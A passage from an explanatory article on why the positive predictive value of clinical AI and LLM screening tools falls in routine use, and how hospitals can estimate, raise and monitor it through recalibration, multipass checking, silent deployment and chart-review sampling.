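Physicians gave no feedback on 1,095 flags, so selective feedback could have a large effect on PPV. The true PPV would be 73% if physicians would have agreed with 80% of those flags, and 46% if they would have agreed with 40%. Even if all 1,095 had been correct, PPV would be only 87%, so selective feedback can't explain the whole fall from 98%.

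### How much prevalence explains

Measured prevalence fell from about 38% in the development set to about 17% in routine use. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at 0.91 and 0.99, this fall would have lowered PPV from 98% to 95%. By this calculation, the fall in prevalence accounts for 3 of the 39 percentage points by which PPV dropped, and the fall in specificity from 0.99 to 0.87 accounts for nearly all the rest.

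However, the split depends on the order of the steps. Lowering specificity first takes PPV from 98% to 81%, and then lowering prevalence takes it to 60%. Prevalence then appears to account for 21 points instead of 3, because lower prevalence reduces PPV much more when a tool makes many false positives than when it makes almost none.

When the drop is measured in odds, each cause's contribution is the same whatever order the causes are considered in. The odds that a flag was correct fell from about 55 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1, a factor of 38. Lower prevalence accounts for a factor of 2.8, the higher false positive rate for 13, and lower sensitivity for 1.06, which multiply to about 38.

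This arithmetic doesn't explain why specificity fell. The tool may have met harder patients, or physicians may have judged the same kinds of patients differently. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, separate the two possibilities with this formula:

change in error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Z₀ and Z₁ are the average errors on a given record under the old and new conditions, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new patients. The first term is the effect of covariate shift, and the second is the effect of concept shift, also called outcome shift. For PPV, the averages cover only flagged patients. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) also separates out the loss on kinds of patients that were rare or absent in the original data.

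To apply the formula to SCM Navigator, someone would have to judge a random sample of live patients by the development standard, but Wang and colleagues reviewed only cases where the tool and the physician disagreed. The development set allows a similar calculation in the other direction, judging the development patients by the deployment standard, because physicians had triaged those patients too.

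### Physicians as the reference standard

A tool that flagged exactly the patients whom the chart reviewers considered eligible would have a PPV of 100% by the reviewers' standard. Physicians had accepted only 55% of those patients, so its PPV by the physicians' standard would be 55%. This is true at any prevalence, so it doesn't depend on the uncertain 38%.

The equivalent figure for o3-mini depends on which eligible patients it missed. If its misses were unrelated to the physicians' decisions, its PPV measured against those decisions would be about 54%. If it flagged every patient the physicians accepted, its PPV would be about 59%. A change in who judged the patients could therefore have produced the whole fall in PPV, even with the same patients and the same tool output.

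| Change to the development figures | Resulting PPV |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Prevalence falls to 17% | 95% |
| Prevalence falls to 17%, and true specificity was 0.95 all along | 79% |
| Same patients, judged by the treating physicians | 54% to 59% |
| *Measured in routine use, reweighted* | *59%* |

The change of judges may also explain much of the apparent fall in prevalence. In the development set, 38% of patients were eligible, and physicians had accepted 55% of those, or about 21% of the whole set. That is close to the 17% in routine use.

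The share of patients that the tool flagged also fell, from about 35% to 26%. This share doesn't depend on a reference standard, so the mix of patients had probably changed somewhat. If the tool's sensitivity and specificity by the reviewers' standard were the same as before, a flag rate of 26% would mean that about 27% of patients after deployment were eligible by that standard, and PPV would be 97%.

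The close match between 59% and the predicted range is partly luck. The physicians' 55% comes from roughly 87 eligible patients, so the true figure could easily be as low as 45% or as high as 65%. Other causes could also have raised and lowered PPV by similar amounts.

### What the disagreements were about

The physicians' written reasons for rejecting flags support the explanation that the standard changed. The most common theme was that the patient was not complex enough. These patients had a condition listed in the prompt, but the physician didn't think they needed co-management. A broad rubric would produce this kind of disagreement.

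The next most common reasons were operational. Some patients were having outpatient surgery, belonged to an outside physician group or were under a different hospital service. Others were going to intensive care, where the co-management team doesn't consult. SCM Navigator has filters for some of these situations, but they evidently missed some patients. A patient with heart failure who goes to intensive care meets the medical criteria, but flagging them doesn't help the team. Better exclusion rules would remove many of these flags without changing the language model.

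Physicians later reviewed the charts of 30 patients from the "not complex enough" group. The co-management team had gone on to see 15 of them during the same admission, but not the other 15. The reviewers concluded that the treating physician had made a mistake in 12 cases, 6 from each set, for example by overlooking atrial fibrillation or diabetes that required insulin. They attributed 14 of the other rejections to differences in practice style and 4 to operational reasons.

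If physicians had been mistaken about 40% of the 203 flags they rejected, the PPV among cases with feedback would rise from 58% to 75%. If the practice-style cases also counted as correct, as they would under the written rubric, the PPV could reach 94%. Both figures are upper limits because many of the rejections were operational. Still, 94% is close to the PPV on the development set, which again suggests that the tool was applying its rubric much as before.

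*Creation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool to Screen Surgical Patients* reports that many of the patients whom physicians first declined were referred to the team later in the same admission. A later referral doesn't show that the original flag was right. One such patient met the rubric but was referred only after developing a need for oxygen, which nobody could have known about the day before surgery.

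The review of errors also covered only the flags that physicians rejected, so it could raise the estimated PPV but not lower it. Nobody rechecked the 284 flags that physicians accepted, and some of those patients may not have needed co-management.

Of the 19 patients the tool missed, the reviewers found only 2 in which o3-mini had misread a clear note. In 7, the criteria were incomplete; for example, they left out active substance use. The other cases included poor or missing notes, patients who developed complications, and probable misclicks by the physician. A more capable model given the same prompt and notes would therefore fix few of these errors.

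### The influence of the tool on the physicians

Physicians saw the tool's answer before giving their own. A physician who sees an "Affirmative" with a supporting quotation may accept a patient they would otherwise have passed over, which raises the measured PPV. After a "Negative", they may not look closely enough to notice that the tool missed a patient. Wang and colleagues confirmed that many physicians who gave no feedback still used the tool as a first screen. The corrected sensitivity of 0.86 is therefore probably too high.

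PPV did not end up well above the 54% to 59% expected from physicians' earlier, independent decisions, as it should have if the flags had persuaded many of them. Either the flags had little influence or the operational errors offset it, and the published counts are not enough to determine which.

Patients whom physicians confirm as candidates also don't always receive co-management. Shah and colleagues report that the team sees only 50% of them. If a flag counted as correct only when a physician confirmed it and the team then saw the patient, PPV would be about 29%. Stanford has kept the tool, and Shah Lab's page, last updated in August 2026, lists it among seven automations that the hospital uses.

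## When a low positive predictive value is acceptable and how to raise it

A hospital can reasonably keep a tool whose flags are mostly wrong if the flags are easy and safe to check and a missed patient may be seriously harmed. The same PPV would be unacceptable if each flag led straight to surgery.

### What wrong flags cost

The most obvious drawback of false alarms is the time they take to review. At five minutes a chart, the imaginary hospital's reviewers would spend about 56 hours on the 670 charts that the infection tool flags per 10,000 patients, including about 41 hours on patients without an infection.

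Wrong flags can also lead to needless procedures. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, studied two AI systems that mark possible polyps on screen during colonoscopy. Both systems had found every polyp in a benchmark test, but system A marked healthy tissue about five times as often per video frame as system B. The same group of doctors examined 3,047 patients with system A, system B or no AI.

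| | No AI | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | – | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Patients in whom doctors removed tissue that was not a true lesion | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

(The last row covers 1,979 of the patients, presumably those who had tissue removed.)

Doctors using system A found no more adenomas than doctors working without AI, even though the software missed nothing in the benchmark test. Chung and colleagues think frequent false alarms distracted the doctors from real polyps. System A's false marks also tended to stay on the screen longer, so the study can't separate the effects of their number and duration.

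Most evidence on how false alarms affect attention comes from older, rule-based alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction warnings. Estimates of how many overrides were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of harm. Only five of the studies examined patient outcomes.

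A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are tired of alerts either. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a justified decision. A perfectly attentive reviewer would reject the 73% of the imaginary hospital's flags that are wrong. But reviewers may start to reject correct flags too. If they rejected one in ten of the 180 correct flags, they would miss 18 infections, nearly as many as the 20 that the tool misses.

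Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for this kind of decline among 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians' records covered three and a half years and more than a million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

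Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with more visits did not accept fewer reminders, and that acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The number and repetitiveness of alerts therefore seem to matter more than how busy clinicians are or how long they have seen an alert. But the study compared clinicians who may have differed in other ways, and those who received more drug alerts accepted more of the reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload theory. The study also did not measure how many alerts were correct, so its figures can't be converted into a minimum PPV.

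### A screening tool with a PPV of 18%

Screening programmes accept a low PPV because they look for rare, serious conditions, and a positive result leads to a further check before any treatment. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this argument for an image-recognition tool they tested in eastern Taiwan. Trained non-specialist staff photographed the mouths of 602 people with handheld devices. The software rated lesions red (refer to a specialist), yellow (follow up) or green (no action needed).

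The software gave 68 red flags in 4,283 usable images. Three specialists judged 12 of those lesions to be high-risk, for a PPV of 17.6%. Only about four images in a thousand showed a high-risk lesion, so a red flag made a high-risk lesion more than 40 times as likely. A specialist who looked only at the red flags would find a high-risk lesion in about one of every six. The other five people would have an appointment and some worry, which is a small harm compared with missing a cancer.

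The tool's sensitivity is harder to defend. It missed 4 of the 16 high-risk lesions, rating two yellow or green and not detecting the other two. If missed cancers are bad enough to justify five wrong referrals for each correct one, catching more of them probably justifies more wrong referrals. Liu and colleagues suggest testing other cut-offs, but a lower cut-off for red would not help with lesions that the software doesn't detect.

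The study also didn't show that the tool saves work, because the three specialists examined every image. They could see the software's ratings, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

Disputed lesions greatly lowered the PPV. All three specialists initially agreed about 22 of the red flags, and 10 of those were high-risk, a PPV of 45%. That leaves only 2 high-risk lesions among the other 46 red flags. A development set that left out disputed cases would therefore have made the tool's PPV look more than twice as high.

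### Net benefit

To decide whether a PPV is high enough, staff need to decide how many wrong flags they would accept for each correct one. Net benefit is a measure that includes this judgement. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that developers report a measure of this kind alongside the AUROC and a calibration plot. The formula is:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and n is the number of patients. The threshold t is the lowest probability of infection at which staff consider a chart worth reviewing.

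The weight t/(1 − t) follows from that definition. When a patient's probability of infection is exactly t, staff are indifferent between reviewing the chart and leaving it. The expected gain from a review, t times the value of finding an infection, then equals the expected loss, (1 − t) times the burden of a wasted review. The burden of a wasted review is therefore t/(1 − t) times the value of finding an infection. At a t of 10%, this ratio is one-ninth, so staff would review the charts of nine uninfected patients to find one infection.

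For the imaginary hospital's 180 true and 490 false positives per 10,000 patients:

- At t = 10%, net benefit is 0.0180 − 0.0490 × 0.111 = 0.0126.
- At t = 30%, net benefit is 0.0180 − 0.0490 × 0.429 = −0.0030.

The first result is worth as much as finding 126 infections per 10,000 patients with no wasted reviews. The second is negative, so staff with that threshold would be better off reviewing nobody, which has a net benefit of zero.

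Net benefit is positive whenever the PPV is higher than the threshold probability, t. The tool's PPV is 27%, so its net benefit is positive at a threshold of 10% and negative at 30%. A tool with a PPV of 10% would be worth using if staff were willing to open more than ten charts to find one infection.

Staff could also review every chart, but this is better than using the tool only if t is below about 0.2%, the share of unflagged patients who have an infection (20 of 9,330). For any t between 0.2% and 27%, the tool is better than reviewing every chart or none. A decision curve shows these comparisons by plotting the net benefit of each option against t. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference", since t expresses the decision-maker's preference.

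The right t depends on what staff do with a flag. It might be 5% for a nurse deciding whether to open a chart, but would be much higher for a surgeon deciding whether to reopen a wound.

Net benefit also depends on prevalence, so staff need to calculate it with the counts they expect in routine use. On the hospital's enriched development set, net benefit at a t of 30% is 0.21, which makes the tool look clearly worthwhile. The formula also weights every wasted review equally, but if wrong flags make reviewers less attentive, later ones may do more harm than early ones.

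Some false positives may be useful, which the formula doesn't account for. Shashikumar and colleagues had two clinicians review 50 patients whom COMPOSER-LLM, the San Diego sepsis system, had wrongly flagged. The clinicians agreed that 31 (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time of the alert, and such patients might benefit from prompt attention. But the system's design partly explains this result, because it issues alerts for mid-range risk scores only if the LLM has found such a suspicion in the notes. A doctor who had already written down that suspicion may not have needed the alert.

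### Raising the cut-off

If a tool gives each patient a score, the simplest way to raise PPV is to flag only patients with higher scores. Suppose the hospital's tool produces scores, and a higher cut-off has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.2%. The table shows the results per 10,000 patients.

| Cut-off | Infections found | Infections missed | Wrong flags | PPV | Net benefit at t = 10% | Net benefit at t = 30% |
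|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% | 0.0126 | −0.0030 |
| Stricter | 120 | 80 | 80 | 60% | 0.0111 | 0.0086 |

The stricter cut-off more than doubles the PPV but misses four times as many infections. It removes 470 flags, of which 60 (13%) are infections, so those flags are worth reviewing for anyone whose t is below 13%. Staff with a t of 10% should therefore keep the current cut-off, even though most of its flags are wrong. The average PPV of all the flags doesn't show whether the borderline ones are worth reviewing, because it also includes the clearest ones.

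Raising the cut-off also has limits. Dutta and colleagues found that the retrained Epic sepsis model's PPV never exceeded 50% at Mass General Brigham, even at scores that few patients reached. Its net benefit was positive only at low values of t.

### Recalibrating scores to a new prevalence

A cut-off chosen on an enriched set can be far too low in routine use, because the same score corresponds to a lower probability when the condition is rarer. Suppose half the patients in a development set have infections, and 80% of those with a score of 0.80 are infected. If only the prevalence changes, staff can correct the score by rescaling the odds:

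new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. The prevalence odds are 1 to 1 in the balanced set and 1 to 49 at 2% prevalence, so the new odds are 4 to 49, a probability of about 7.5%.

| Score on the balanced set | Probability at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 7.5% |
| 0.90 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 28% |
| 0.98 | 50% |

A hospital that kept a cut-off of 0.50 would flag some patients who were no more likely than average to have an infection. It would need a cut-off of about 0.84 on the old scale to flag only patients with at least a 10% chance of infection.

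Rescaling keeps patients in the same order, so it doesn't remove any flags by itself. PPV rises only when staff apply their cut-off to the corrected probabilities, and they then miss the same infections as if they had raised the old cut-off directly. But rescaling lets them choose the new cut-off before they have any labelled cases from routine use, as long as they have an estimate of prevalence.

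Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of correction on 30 medical image classification tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy, in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained a neural network for each task and set aside a development test set with equal numbers of images from each class. They then used other held-out images to create test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

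The networks' probabilities became less accurate as the class frequencies moved further from the balanced set. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides a network's raw outputs by a single number, did not fix this. In a two-class task, it leaves a score of 0.50 at 0.50, but the correct value at 2% prevalence is 0.02. Godau and colleagues therefore also added a constant for each class and fitted the correction using the expected prevalences. This kept calibration error close to zero even when their prevalence estimates were slightly wrong.

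Cut-offs tuned on the balanced set did not transfer to the new test sets. Choosing the most probable class after recalibration led to 25% fewer misclassified images on average than doing so without recalibration. The researchers didn't report the effect on PPV. Even with recalibration, F1 could still differ by up to 0.35 between the development and deployment test sets, so the development results were not a reliable guide to performance.

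The experiment was also easier than a real deployment. Both test sets for each task came from the same collection of images, so the case mix hardly changed. A ratio of ten to one corresponds to a prevalence of about 9% in a two-class task, while the imaginary hospital's ratio of 49 to one corresponds to 2%. If routine patients also included more look-alikes, the corrected figure of 7.5% would be too high.

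The original scores must also be well calibrated, and LLMs' stated confidence often isn't. In the film-review test described earlier, Qwen3-32B gave more than half of its answers a confidence of exactly 95%. Rescaling from a balanced set to 2% prevalence would turn every 95% "yes" into 28%, and staff still couldn't tell which of them were more likely to be right.

### Tools that return only a label

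Some LLM tools return only a label for each patient, so staff have no scores to rescale and cannot change the cut-off that determines which patients are flagged.

*A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents an LLM proofreader for radiology reports. For each report, the LLM returns either "no error" or a quotation of the suspected error with a reason. It doesn't give a confidence score, so a radiologist who gets too many flags can't ask to see only the most certain tenth.

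Developers can obtain a confidence score using one of the methods described earlier, flag only the cases where repeated runs agree, or tell the model to flag only definite infections. Any of these changes will alter sensitivity and specificity by an unknown amount, so the hospital has to test the tool again. Requiring repeated runs to agree doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes every time.

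The LLM can also sort its flags into strong and weak tiers. At Stanford, physicians agreed with 63% of the strong flags and 23% of the weak ones. Suppose the imaginary hospital's 670 flags included 300 strong ones, of which 150 were infections, and 370 weak ones, of which 30 were. The PPV would be 50% for strong flags and 8% for weak ones. Staff with a t of 10% would review only the strong flags and miss another 30 infections. Staff with a t of 5% would review both tiers but could start with the strong flags to find most of the flagged infections sooner.

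### Filtering cases before the LLM reads them

A hospital can also raise prevalence by running the tool only on patients who are more likely to have the condition. In a secondary analysis of COMPOSER-LLM on past data, Shashikumar and colleagues included only patients for whom doctors had already ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. PPV rose from 52.9% to 80.1%, and sensitivity among those patients was 74.5%. But the filter removes every septic patient whose infection doctors do not yet suspect, and those patients might benefit most from an alert.

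Filtering suits retrospective quality review better, because nobody needs the answer urgently. *Scalable screening for emergency department missed opportunities for diagnosis* describes a test at ten US emergency departments. The departments already used triggers, simple rules that pick out visits with a higher than average chance of a diagnostic error. One trigger selects patients who return within 72 hours and are then admitted. Emergency physicians reviewed random samples of the visits that the triggers picked out, and an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the same visits.

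| Trigger | Visits with a missed opportunity for diagnosis | LLM's specificity | PPV after the LLM | Missed opportunities the LLM overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return within 72 hours, with admission | 11% | 57% | 20% | 3 of 21 |
| Return within 10 days, with intensive care | 18% | 43% | 28% | 0 of 5 |
| Move from ward to intensive care within 24 hours | 19% | 65% | 26% | 8 of 18 |

The published percentages imply the counts in the last column. They also imply that the LLM flagged 147 of about 315 visits. If physicians read only the flagged charts, at a median of five minutes each, they would do less than half the work but miss 11 of the 44 diagnostic errors.

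The preprint's abstract nevertheless says that reviewing only the LLM's flags cut review time by up to half "without missed errors for these triggers". That was true only of the intensive care returns, which contained five errors. *Screening for Emergency Department Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (2026), a conference abstract on the same study, gives the same accuracy figures but does not make this claim.

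The LLM's specificity was low, probably because the triggers had removed the easy cases. Every remaining patient had come back or become sicker, which can happen even after a correct diagnosis. A flag from the LLM nearly doubled the odds of an error. The imaginary hospital's antibiotics filter had the same weakness.

The researchers also built a new trigger that combined rules with the LLM to look for certain urgent conditions among patients admitted within nine days of a first visit. The LLM flagged 110 of 207 visits, and the PPV was 45% in a blinded review of 40 visits. That PPV implies that only about 50 of the 110 were missed opportunities, although the preprint describes all 110 that way.

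A filter also misses some cases. A misdiagnosed patient who goes to a different hospital never sets off a trigger, and the sensitivity figures above don't count these patients. If a filter keeps 90% of infected patients and the tool then flags 90% of those, together they find only 81% of infected patients.

### Checking flags with a second LLM pass

In a second pass, an LLM rechecks the flags from the first and discards those it considers wrong. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tested this approach on 1,000 real radiology reports with no inserted errors. They compared three versions of their proofreader:

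- **One pass.** OpenAI's o3 read the whole report, looked for errors and checked its own findings, all in one prompt.
- **Two passes.** A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, first removed headers, patient history and other text outside the findings and conclusion. Then o3 did the same job as before.
- **Three passes.** After the same clean-up, o3 listed possible errors in one prompt and checked them in another.

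Physicians then reviewed every flagged report.

| Version | True errors found | False positives | PPV | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 12 | 179 | 0.063 | $9.72 |
| Two passes | 13 | 151 | 0.079 | $6.85 |
| Three passes | 14 | 74 | 0.159 | $5.57 |

The three-pass version reduced the number of reports people had to review from 192 to 88, by the paper's count (the table's figures add up to 191 for the one-pass version). Both versions found about the same number of true errors, and the difference of two could easily be chance. Radiologists would open about six flagged reports per true error with the three-pass version, compared with 16 with the one-pass version. GPT-4's PPV on ordinary head CT reports was about the same as the one-pass version's.

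It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the third pass. According to the preprint, the checking prompt ran 88 times, and the final output also contained 88 flagged reports. The counts also match in two smaller sets of chest X-ray reports, with 15 checks and 15 final flags in one and 19 of each in the other. If these counts are right, the checker didn't reject anything, and the improvement over two passes came from giving o3 a separate prompt for finding errors. Kim and colleagues describe the checker as removing false positives, so they may instead have undercounted the checks. A hospital copying the design should record how many flags enter and leave each pass.

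The gain also depended on the model. With the smaller o4-mini instead of o3, the three-pass version's PPV was only 0.081. In a sample of the three-pass version's remaining false positives with o3, about half were objections to wording that radiologists would accept, and most of the rest were claimed contradictions that the report didn't support. These may take longer to check than a mismatched date in a header, so reviewers' time may fall by less than the number of flags. However, the reviewers counted typing errors and anything they couldn't confirm from the images as false positives, which lowered the measured PPV.

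The physicians read only reports that at least one version had flagged, so the number of errors that all three versions missed is unknown. A checking pass can't recover a case that the first pass missed, and it may discard some correct flags.

Suppose the imaginary hospital added a checker that kept 95% of the correct flags and rejected 60% of the wrong ones. Reviewers would find 171 infections among 367 flagged charts, for a PPV of 47%, and nine more infections would be missed. If the checker instead repeated the first pass's errors on red but healing wounds and rejected only 20% of the wrong flags, PPV would rise to just 30%, and the same nine infections would still be missed.

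## Estimating positive predictive value before launch and measuring it afterwards

A hospital can estimate PPV roughly before it connects a tool to its systems, and much better by running the tool on live patients without showing anyone the output. It has to keep measuring PPV after launch because patients, notes and models change. The early steps take little work and the later ones take many hours of chart review, so it makes sense to do them in order and stop if the tool fails.

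### Restating development results at the local prevalence

The easiest way to estimate PPV before launch is to calculate it from the development set's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence expected in use. Liaqat, Helvaci and colleagues (2026) did this in *ASD-FEAT* for a tool that predicts autism from three-minute videos of young children playing with an adult. Human coders recorded behaviours such as looking at the adult's face, smiling and making sounds, and a classifier predicted autism from those records. With sensitivity and specificity both about 81%, and autism in about 7.5% of the study group, PPV was 26.0%.

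About 3.2% of US children have autism. At that prevalence the PPV is 12.8%, so about seven in eight positive results would be wrong. When software coded the behaviours too, PPV fell from 19.8% to 9.2%. Liaqat and colleagues concluded that the tool is not adequate as a screening test on its own but might be one input to a multi-stage screening process.

Restating PPV at a common prevalence also makes results from differently enriched groups comparable. In a subset of visits where each child played with both an examiner and a parent, 14.7% of visits involved a child with autism and the PPV was 42.1%, which looks far better than the full group's 26.0%. At 3.2% prevalence, the subset's PPV is 13.5%, almost the same as the full group's.

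Small samples can distort the calculation. For one version of the tool, the paper gives a restated PPV of 22.2%, with a confidence interval from 1.9% to 42.5%. That version's average sensitivity (50.9%) and specificity (86.5%) imply a PPV of only 11%. The difference probably arose because the researchers restated the PPV in each of about ten small test groups and then averaged the results, so one group with hardly any false positives could raise the mean. Adding up the counts from all the groups before applying the formula once is safer.

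The calculation corrects only for prevalence. It assumes that sensitivity and specificity will be the same in use, although the case mix, the records and the people judging the flags may all differ. The predicted value was far too high for SCM Navigator (95% predicted, about 59% in use) and too low for Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the abstract-screening experiment (about 5% predicted, 9.6% observed).

A hospital should therefore calculate a range of PPVs. The imaginary hospital expects that 2% of its surgical patients have an infection, but the true figure might be from 1% to 4%. Based on its 300 uninfected charts, the tool's true specificity could plausibly be from 92% to 97%. The worst combination gives a PPV of 10% and the best gives 56%. If reviewers would find even 56% too low, the hospital can end the evaluation there.

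### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

Often nobody knows the local prevalence. Once a tool is running on live records, though, staff can count its flags without opening a chart. The flag rate is the share of all patients that the tool flags, and it consists of true and false positives:

flag rate = sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev)

Solving this for prevalence gives:

prev = (flag rate + spec − 1) / (sens + spec − 1)

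Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The imaginary hospital's tool flags 670 of 10,000 patients, or 6.7%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the estimated prevalence is 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. This estimate is correct, but only because the assumed specificity is exact. The table shows how the estimate changes when the assumed specificity is slightly wrong.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence | Implied PPV |
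|---|---|---|
| 97% | 4.3% | 57% |
| 96% | 3.1% | 42% |
| 95% | 2.0% | 27% |
| 94% | 0.8% | 11% |
| 93% | Below zero | – |

The hospital cannot tell from its development set which of these rows is correct. At a specificity of 95%, false positives make up about 5 of the 6.7 percentage points, and the estimate depends on the small remainder. Lowering the assumed specificity by one point removes more than half of that remainder. The assumed sensitivity hardly matters. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimated prevalence would be 2.3% and the PPV would still be 27%.

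The formula works better as a check on specificity. False positives cannot outnumber flags, so if a tool had a specificity of 95% in development but flags only 3% of live patients, its live specificity must be about 97% or higher. If the formula gives a prevalence below zero, at least one of the development figures does not hold for live patients.

The estimate is much less sensitive to the assumed specificity when a condition is common. SCM Navigator's flag rate implied that about 27% of live patients were eligible, and lowering the assumed specificity from 99% to 98% changes the estimate by less than a percentage point. But counting flags could not have revealed that the treating physicians would judge eligibility more strictly than the chart reviewers had.

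### Silent deployment

In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe software for running models silently at Stanford, hiding their output from clinicians. They tried it on 12 models that predict whether a blood test result will be abnormal. The models are random forests, which combine many decision trees, rather than LLMs. Each ran when a clinician signed the order for the test it predicts.

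The team had trained the models on orders from 2015 to 2021 in the university's research warehouse. The silent trial lasted five weeks in early 2023 and cost less than $300 in cloud computing. All 12 models had a lower AUROC on live data than on past data. The drop averaged about 0.05 and ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium (0.79 to 0.71). Abnormal sodium results were more common in the live period, at 17% against 12%. That increase by itself would raise PPV, so someone who looked only at PPV might have missed the drop in AUROC.

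Corbin and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The patients may have changed, some data in the warehouse may not have been available when the live model ran, and the match between the two data sources was imperfect. They did not measure these effects separately. A hospital can decide whether to launch without separating them, because the silent results include them all. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision on those results whenever possible.

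A silent run can also expose a badly designed development set. For example, developers may have excluded patients who were later diagnosed with a urinary infection. Nobody knows those diagnoses yet when the tool runs at 6 am, so live use will include those patients.

Laboratory results arrive on their own, so Corbin and colleagues could score their models automatically. For wound infections, people have to read charts. The imaginary hospital could run its trial like this:

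- Fix the prompt, model version and cut-off before the first patient.
- Run the tool on every eligible patient in turn, at the hour it will run in use, including patients with missing notes.
- Save the exact text the model received, its answer and the time.
- Wait until the outcome is known, then have reviewers judge the charts without knowing which ones the tool flagged. They should use the standard that will apply after launch.

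Reviewing consecutive patients keeps staff from skipping difficult cases. Saving the model's input text lets them check later whether the model misread a note or never received it. For dangerous conditions, the hospital also needs to decide beforehand what reviewers will do if they find a patient who needs immediate treatment.

### How many charts to review

To measure PPV, reviewers only need to read flagged charts. The 95% margin of error is approximately:

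margin = 1.96 × √(PPV × (1 − PPV) / number of flags reviewed)

| Flags reviewed | Margin if PPV is near 50% | Margin if PPV is near 27% | Patients screened to get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 12 points | 750 |
| 200 | 7 points | 6 points | 3,000 |
| 800 | 3.5 points | 3 points | 12,000 |

The last column is calculated for a tool that flags 6.7% of patients. Reviewing 200 flags at five minutes a chart takes about 17 hours, which most hospitals could manage. Collecting that many flags may be harder, since a hospital with 250 eligible patients a month would need a year.

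The staff may not need to review that many flags. Suppose they consider a chart worth opening if it has at least a 10% chance of showing an infection. After three months they have reviewed 50 flags, and 14 were correct. The PPV is 28%, with a plausible range of about 16% to 42%. The range is wide, but all of it is above 10%, so the staff can go ahead.

Measuring sensitivity takes far more work than measuring positive predictive value, because reviewers have to look for infections that the tool missed. To measure a sensitivity near 90% to within about six points, they need around 100 true cases. At 2% prevalence, they would have to read about 5,000 patients' charts, which would take more than 400 hours.

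Reviewers can reduce the work by reading every flagged chart and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Among 5,000 patients, the tool flags 335. If reviewers read one in ten of the other 4,665 charts, each missed infection they find counts as ten. The same reweighting corrects for verification bias, but because the hospital chose this sample at random, it does not have to assume anything about why reviewers checked some patients and not others.

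The table assumes that the tool missed 10 of the 100 infections.

| Unflagged charts read | Total charts read | Missed infections expected in the sample | Estimated sensitivity if the sample holds one more than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 10 | 89% |
| One in two | 2,668 | 5 | 88% |
| One in five | 1,268 | 2 | 86% |
| One in ten | 802 | 1 | 82% |

Reading one in ten unflagged charts cuts the work by 84%, but the sensitivity estimate then depends on whether a single chart is in the sample. If reviewers find no missed infections, they will estimate a sensitivity of 100%. The PPV estimate is precise to within about five points in every row because reviewers always read all the flagged charts.

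Reviewers can use the same hours better by sampling more heavily where missed infections are likely. Suppose 465 of the unflagged patients received antibiotics after surgery, and this group contains 8 of the 10 missed infections. Reviewers could read all 465 charts and one in ten of the other 4,200. Including the flagged charts, that makes 1,220, slightly fewer than in the one-in-five row. They would find the eight missed infections in the antibiotics group, and only the other two would depend on which charts were sampled. Charts from the antibiotics group need a weight of one, and charts sampled from the rest need a weight of ten. Without these weights, infections would look much more common than they are.

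### Monitoring after launch

The most reliable way to monitor PPV is to continue using the silent trial's method on a smaller scale. Clinician feedback can't replace this because clinicians choose which flags to comment on.

Suppose the imaginary hospital reviews 50 randomly chosen flags a month. If the PPV is steady at 27%, chance alone will make the monthly figure vary from about 15% to 39%. If the PPV really fell to 15%, a single month's figure would drop below that range only about half the time. Pooling three months of reviews (150 flags) would reveal the fall more than nine times in ten. Each sample should also include a few unflagged charts, to pick up missed infections. Reviewers should occasionally judge some old charts again to check that their standard has not changed.

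Between reviews, staff can plot the flag rate, which needs no chart reading. Guan and colleagues list other such measures, including the model's stated confidence and how stable its answers are. A sudden jump in any of them can reveal a renamed note type or a new template within days. Smaller changes are easy to miss. In a hospital that screens 1,000 patients a month, a flag rate of 6.7% varies by chance between about 5% and 8%, so one month's figure would probably look normal even if a new template made the tool flag an extra 1% of uninfected patients.

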